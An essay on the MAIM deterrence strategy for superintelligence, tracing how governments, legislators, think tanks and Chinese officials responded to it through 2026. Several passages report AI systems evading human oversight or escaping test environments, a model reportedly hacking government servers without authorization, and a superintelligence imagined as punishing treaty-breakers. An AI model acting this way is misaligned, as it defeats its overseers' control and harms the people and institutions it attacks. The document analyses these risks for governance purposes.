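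The bombing of Osirak also lends some support to the worry about secrecy. Afterward, Iraq turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites, and historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Iraq was reacting to an actual attack, so this doesn't show that a published threat would have the same effect. But a state that believed such a threat would have a similar reason to hide its work.

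Covert sabotage such as Stuxnet does little to change the law. States create customary international law by acting in a certain way in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and a government that denies sabotaging a plant hasn't claimed any right to do so. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyberwar organized by a NATO-affiliated center, treats Stuxnet as a use of force. It records a split among the lawyers involved over whether Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to respond with force.

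States' declared norms even moved the other way. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. Russian hackers still cut off electricity to part of Ukraine that December, but governments evidently don't consider something acceptable just because several of them do it.

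A government that adopted MAIM would be publicly claiming that states may sabotage one another's AI projects, whereas no comparable claim accompanied Stuxnet. This is the best argument that doctrine matters. It applies much more to governments than to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who are private citizens and can't change customary law by writing a paper, though they can make it easier for an official to propose such a claim.

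### Data centers in wartime

The Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centers in March 2026 may have influenced norms more than any paper. Governments and companies now know that such attacks can happen. But the strikes are a poor example of maiming, because the data centers served ordinary cloud customers and the countries involved were already at war for other reasons. Mueller had anticipated this kind of case, writing that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might try to pressure or weaken the other by attacking its AI industry, even if the war was not about AI.

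Attacking a target during a war also raises different legal questions from starting one. During a war, a military may attack a building that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. A data center that runs targeting software could meet that test, but the test doesn't give anyone the right to start a war because of what a data center might produce next year.

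People could still confuse preventive attacks on data centers with wartime ones. If commanders routinely treat data centers as targets in wartime, they will develop plans and weapons for attacking them, and an airstrike on one will seem less strange in a crisis. The MAIM debate would then be a minor cause of the change, because armed forces already use AI to choose targets. That gives their enemies a strong reason to attack the computers that run it, whether or not they are concerned about superintelligence.

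### The case for openness

Governments can think of preventive attack without reading about it in a published paper. American officials secretly discussed attacking China's nuclear program in 1964, and any intelligence agency that takes superintelligence seriously will probably consider sabotage. If people discuss the idea only in secret, the officials who like it may never hear objections like RAND's.

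Secret threats also can't deter anyone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed its leaders. It didn't tell the Americans, so the system couldn't discourage them from attacking. MAIM would have the same problem if China had resolved to sabotage an American project to fully automate AI research but nobody in Washington knew.

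This is a good argument for telling a rival, but not necessarily for telling the public. In August 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Similar hints reached other governments and then the newspapers. China agreed to talks within weeks, probably in part because of the hints. But the hints also made China fear a surprise attack, and in October it put its forces on alert and moved its leaders out of Beijing. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bluffing.

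Public discussion has an advantage over private warnings, because a government can publicly commit itself to limits as well as threats and will face consequences if it breaks them. It could say that it would never kill researchers, attack a power plant that supplies a hospital, or use missiles against a civilian data center in peacetime. Such a pledge would be much narrower than Mazarr's pledge not to attack AI projects at all, and a government that believed in MAIM could still make it. Hendrycks and Khoja have suggested which projects states should threaten, but governments would also need to agree on which kinds of attack remain off limits.

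## What officials and legislators have taken up

No government appears to have endorsed MAIM in public. Searches of US congressional hearings and British parliamentary records found no official using the name, although a search can miss written answers that witnesses submit after a hearing.

A government could still have adopted the idea under another description. The best evidence of influence would be an official document that names MAIM. An official's proposal to deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to disable the project would be weaker evidence. A general worry about a race or about losing control of AI would be weaker still, because officials could have picked that up almost anywhere. Even a close match in reasoning wouldn't prove influence, since people were discussing most of MAIM's parts before March 2025.

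### The hearing that came closest

Officials and legislators came closest to taking up MAIM at *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing the House Select Committee on the CCP held on June 25, 2025, a little over three months after the paper came out. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy; and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Between them, the members and witnesses raised nearly every part of the argument for MAIM.

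| Part of the argument | Who raised it at the hearing |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence could bring dominance | Rep. Ritchie Torres said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century |
| A rival could lose control of its AI | Rep. Jill Tokuda asked whether this could have global consequences even if American AI was safe |
| Automated AI research is the red line | Beall |
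| States must watch for it | Clark wanted intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese AI could do AI research |
| Data centers can be attacked | Mahnken said that they would be targets |
| States should threaten to sabotage a project that crosses the line | Nobody |

Rep. Nathaniel Moran asked for the red line "where we cannot allow the Chinese to crossover." Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI can "build itself and build its successors," which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion. Moran agreed. His phrase "cannot allow" implies that the United States would act, but neither of them said how. Beall then recommended government testing and better technical training for officials, and Moran returned to the subject of winning the race.

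The exchange only partly matches MAIM's reasoning, since it involves much the same red line but no threat to enforce it. Rep. Neal Dunn had already asked Mahnken for "strategically destabilizing red lines" in Chinese AI. Mahnken replied that Chinese commanders might trust algorithms too much, which suggests he didn't have a threshold for AI research in mind.

The missing threat is more striking because American bombers had struck Iran's nuclear sites three days before the hearing, and Hendrycks and Khoja would later use the campaign against Iran's program as their model for MAIM. Mahnken mentioned Iran at the hearing only while discussing how well export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Beall both wanted to slow China down by restricting its access to American technology. Those restrictions are part of an ordinary competition, in which the United States tries to stay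 ahead and nobody expects it to accept limits in return.

Beall's own remedy was an agreement. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) compared the moment to the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived," and suggested that a treaty might be necessary. In his spoken testimony, he left out the line about the race and the word "treaty," but still proposed a narrow dialogue with China if each country could verify what the other was doing. He may have been short of time, or he may have thought the stronger version would not appeal to a committee that wanted to win the race.

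Beall could have arrived at his red line without *Superintelligence Strategy*, though he may well have read it. In March 2024, a year before the paper came out, Western and Chinese scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

### Washington's other priorities

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, is a good test of the MAIM paper's influence because the paper argued against the commission's main proposal. On November 19, 2024, the commission made 32 recommendations, the first of which was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the plan with Axios (2025) a month before the paper appeared.

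Two years later, Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was its vice chair, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission made 30 recommendations that November. The AI measures summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are much more modest. The commission wanted independent security reviews before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, whose files are free to download, for sensitive purposes such as running critical infrastructure. It also wanted companies that sell advanced chips to China to certify that the sales wouldn't use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed.

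The summary mentions neither a Manhattan Project nor sabotage of AI projects. The commission may have dropped the idea of a Manhattan Project for reasons other than the paper, since by 2026 private companies were spending far more on AI than Congress was likely to, and cheap Chinese models had become a more immediate problem. The commission's recent work is evidence only of general concern about competition.

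The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does use the word "sabotage," but about undersea cables. In its *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025), it asked Congress for a program to counter Chinese and Russian sabotage of cables, and in 2026 it wanted the United States to have jurisdiction over more cases of deliberate damage. A government that treats covert damage to cables as a crime would find it awkward to tell Americans that similar damage to their data centers was part of a stable order.

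*Two Loops*, a March 2026 staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, raises a different problem for MAIM. It argues that open models let China use AI across its factories, which then produce data that improves its AI, and that this process depends less and less on having the best chips. If that's right, destroying a big training cluster would stop a recursion but leave much of China's advantage in industrial AI intact. That outcome is consistent with MAIM, which accepts ordinary competition, but it gives an American official who mainly fears Chinese industry little reason to be interested in the idea.

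The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models on November 20. In the foreword, the chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and good enough. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and they recommended punishing those who extract them illegally. The punishment is meant to deter copying an AI rather than trying to build a superintelligence.

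Wildeford and Delaney thought China could tolerate an American lead partly because it could steal American models. If Washington succeeded in making those models much harder to copy, Chinese leaders who feared falling behind would have one less alternative to sabotage and could be more likely to attempt it.

The White House hasn't publicly adopted MAIM's reasoning either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centers that could withstand the most capable state attackers, a level of protection that Hendrycks advises AI developers not to seek. The plan was referring to data centers for military and intelligence work, so it only partly conflicts with his advice. The National Security Strategy, as excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), mostly discusses AI in terms of keeping American technology and standards ahead. Both documents reflect the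 general concern about racing.

Many legislators were worried about more immediate problems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable where one member worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, and another about AI-made pornography of real people. A third feared that an AI might stop American forces from using lethal force because it considered the act immoral. Some of the fears concerned "destruction," but they don't amount to a view about deterring China.

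### Britain and Europe

The House of Lords put advanced AI on its agenda three times in January 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, the first debate responded to a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control." The warning is evidence of official attention to AI escaping human control, but that is only one of the two dangers behind MAIM, and the warning doesn't involve threatening whoever built the AI.

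On January 26, members asked directly about superintelligence. The minister stressed working with developers and other governments, according to the exchange published by Westminster Brief. Three days later, the Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence, an idea that Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed as aspirational.

In that debate, Lord Clement-Jones (2026, *Superintelligent AI*) welcomed Lord Hunt of Kings Heath's suggestion that Britain copy its approach to embryo research. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended banning research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilization, and Parliament later made this law. The limit shows that a red line can be partly arbitrary but very easy to understand. It works because British researchers need a license and can go to prison for breaking it. Nobody could enforce a limit on a foreign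 AI lab that way. MAIM is supposed to solve that problem, but the Lords were discussing an agreement instead.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires AI companies that sign it to protect their most capable models from disloyal insiders and from outside attackers who don't work for a state. Hendrycks recommends much the same, but the overlap is a coincidence that could be mistaken for MAIM's influence. The code doesn't tell companies to remain vulnerable to foreign governments, and it requires them to consider other likely attackers too. Stopping criminals is easier than stopping a superpower, so two groups of experts could easily have started with the same standard.

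These British and European examples all count as general concern. Middle powers also have less use for MAIM, because most of them couldn't credibly threaten an American or Chinese project and wouldn't be the first target of a threat.

### How China describes the danger

MAIM can't be mutual unless Chinese leaders think in similar terms. The best-informed public descriptions give reason to doubt that they did in early 2026. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, testified to Congress on April 16 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool. That fits the emphasis on factories in *Two Loops*.

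A government with little interest in building superintelligence can still fear a rival that builds it. But it would have to believe that the rival might succeed, and some Chinese scholars don't. The introduction to *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the political economist Di Dongsheng, contrasts an American "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" with Chinese pragmatism, and reports that Di expects America's AI bubble to burst. A Chinese official who agreed with Di would have no reason to risk a war by sabotaging American labs, because the official would expect the market to stop them anyway.

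Other Chinese experts have worried about AI and nuclear deterrence for years. A study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts feared AI would make retaliation harder and miscalculation more likely. They were especially concerned that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose weaknesses in command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack. These fears overlap with MAIM's premise that AI could undermine a nuclear deterrent, but the experts' examples were weapons such as an AI-guided antiship missile, which China can respond to with better defenses and more warheads. The study predates the MAIM debate, so it can't show that MAIM inspired these fears.

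In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Washington openly aims at "winning the AI race" and has recently tightened export controls, screened investments and blacklisted Chinese companies in the name of national security. American officials probably regard these measures as milder than sabotage, but Xiao's account suggests that a Chinese reader could see them as part of the same campaign as sabotage. So even if an escalation ladder begins with covert interference, Beijing might think that escalation started several steps earlier.

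Official Chinese warnings became more pointed later in the year. In September, Gunitsky (2026) reported in *We're all going to die?* that China's minister of state security had written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. China's internet regulator had also warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. In November, the party journal *Qiushi* discussed an intelligence explosion.

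The minister's warning matters most for MAIM because his ministry handles much of China's foreign espionage and would probably help decide what Chinese leaders hear about American labs. But fearing that American AI will hack Chinese power stations is different from fearing that the United States will dominate the world, and better cybersecurity is an obvious answer to the first fear. Gunitsky's report does not suggest that the minister threatened to stop American AI development, so his warning is also a general concern, though it is closer to MAIM's premise than anything Chan described in April.

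### Whether analysts already know the argument

In March 2025, Hendrycks admitted that Chinese officials probably weren't thinking about mutual sabotage. Six months later, he and Khoja asserted that "many analysts in the US national security establishment are aware" of the observations behind MAIM, and that people should assume Chinese analysts are equally alert. This is in tension with his earlier admission, and they didn't name any analysts or cite a document.

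There is some indirect evidence for the American half. RAND, which quickly criticized the paper, does a lot of work for the Pentagon. A former Pentagon official told Congress about two of the paper's main observations, that superintelligence could be catastrophic in the wrong hands and that the danger starts with automated research. Someone in the intelligence agencies has very likely come across ideas that members of Congress were discussing in an open hearing.

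Government analysts who know about MAIM don't necessarily accept the argument for it. The analysts who have written the most about it publicly are at RAND, and most of them think it's a bad idea. Those in government might agree with the paper more than analysts outside government do, or they might consider it one of dozens of scenarios. No public survey or official assessment settles this.

The assertion about China is weaker because Hendrycks and Khoja present it as an assumption. It's a reasonable assumption for a cautious planner, who shouldn't count on an adversary being slow, but it isn't evidence for a forecast. Predicting that China will sabotage an American recursion requires knowing what Chinese leaders believe, and Chan's testimony is evidence against that prediction. The warnings of late 2026 support the assertion somewhat, but they came a year after it.

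### The proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, automated AI research, which MAIM treats as a red line, was close to the center of American AI policy. In September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more outside observers and for labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). In November, the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) urged Congress to act on automated AI research, which it described as a potential threat to the world.

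Amodei published a more detailed plan that month. He wanted the government to be able to block risky training and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The waiting period would apply to the same step that rivals are meant to watch under MAIM. If other countries knew the wait had begun, they would also have some of the warning time that David Abecassis feared they wouldn't get in a recursion.

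Two 90-day waits would use up a company's six-month lead over rivals that didn't wait, so the company would want China to adopt the same rule. MAIM's proponents would say that threats could bring this about, but Amodei's plan relies on American law.

Three proposals in Congress take a similar approach. According to a December article in the newsletter Transformer, "The strongest AI bills yet," each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That rule alone would do little about a recursion, because a company can run one inside its own data centers without releasing anything. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would address recursion more directly by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting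 the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

These proposals apply to American companies rather than foreign ones, so they aren't versions of MAIM. They would still make MAIM easier to carry out, because a government can't comply with another country's red line unless it can restrain its own labs. If Beijing warned an American president about a company's recursion, the bills would give the president more legal ways to stop the company than current law does.

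The two governments didn't publicly discuss sabotage in their diplomacy either. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the two leaders met in Shenzhen two months later. Neither is publicly known to have threatened the other's AI projects at these meetings or proposed rules on sabotaging them.

An incident reported during the September visit exposed a problem for MAIM. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert recalls that on the second day, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers in June. Alpert considers the breach the first sign that AI could take hostile action without a political decision behind it. If such a model had damaged a Chinese data center instead, China might have mistaken the damage for the first step in a deliberate American escalation and responded.

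### Restraint with and without threats

In late 2026, scholars writing about restraint mostly looked for ways to make it attractive or verifiable. Martin and Kelly argue in the law and security journal Just Security that restraint is already rational for each country. If they are right, a government needs to convince its rival of this more than it needs to frighten that rival.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other before starting any training run above a certain size. Each could check the other's compliance through chip records and inspections. Both would keep developing AI, but neither could easily surprise the other. They would also agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the response, which could in principle include sabotage.

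Daley's precedent is the 1963 negotiations over nuclear tests, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Americans asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the two governments had no scientific formula for deciding how much doubt to accept. They ended up banning tests everywhere except underground, where checking was hardest. Governments that tried to define a recursion might similarly regulate only what they could easily observe.

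Daley thinks an agreement on warnings is most plausible when neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the leader would lose too much by giving warning. He writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Hendrycks and Khoja start from the case Daley finds least promising and propose using threats to create that interest. The two approaches therefore complement each other in theory, but RAND objected that a leader also has the most to gain by defying a threat when its lead could bring lasting dominance.

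In October, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposed a threat that no government would have to carry out. David Manheim wants countries and companies to agree publicly that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this, probably from its training data. If it shared human ideas about treachery, it could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Manheim argues that building it would be even more foolish if it didn't share those ideas.

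In the illustration of RAND's objection, a state gains 100 from success and gives up 5 to try. Suppose a superintelligence that enforced the agreement would make a state that cheated lose 20 instead of gaining 100. With no other deterrent, the state holds back only if it thinks enforcement is more than about 79% likely. If rivals also have a 90% chance of sabotaging the project, a 42% likelihood of enforcement is enough. The threat Manheim describes could therefore support MAIM, even though it doesn't rely on states attacking anyone.

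The difficulty with Manheim's proposal is that a government would try to build a superintelligence that obeyed it. He recognizes this possibility but thinks an AI that ignored other people's agreements would be too untrustworthy even for its owners. Many leaders would probably disagree, since they already employ loyal people who break foreign laws for them. His threat also applies only after countries have made an agreement, whereas states could threaten sabotage without one. He claims only that his proposal would shift the incentives "at least marginally," which seems fair.

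### What secrecy hides

Public records are a poor guide to covert action. The joint House report on Chinese models lists a classified annex after two public ones, one of which covers the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Outsiders cannot know whether the classified pages discuss disrupting such companies or only add evidence to the public findings. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI also had a classified annex, which covered ways of countering adversaries' use of AI.

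The United States has kept a policy on cyber sabotage secret before. In October 2012 President Obama signed a directive that told officials to identify foreign targets for possible American cyberattacks. The public learned its contents only in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked it. A search of congressional hearings during those eight months would have found no sign of the target list.

Outsiders would know if a government had announced MAIM as its doctrine, but they might not hear for decades about a private warning from one government to another, which would be enough for deterrence. Plans to attack foreign data centers may well exist, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare for many operations that their governments never carry out.

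Even a leaked plan would be evidence for MAIM only if it showed that officials meant to stop a particular kind of AI research and intended the other side to know. A plan that only listed data centers as targets in a war over Taiwan would have little to do with superintelligence. To credit Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the plan would also have to mention their paper or something traceable to it, because American officials were choosing targets for cyberattacks more than 12 years before the three wrote it.
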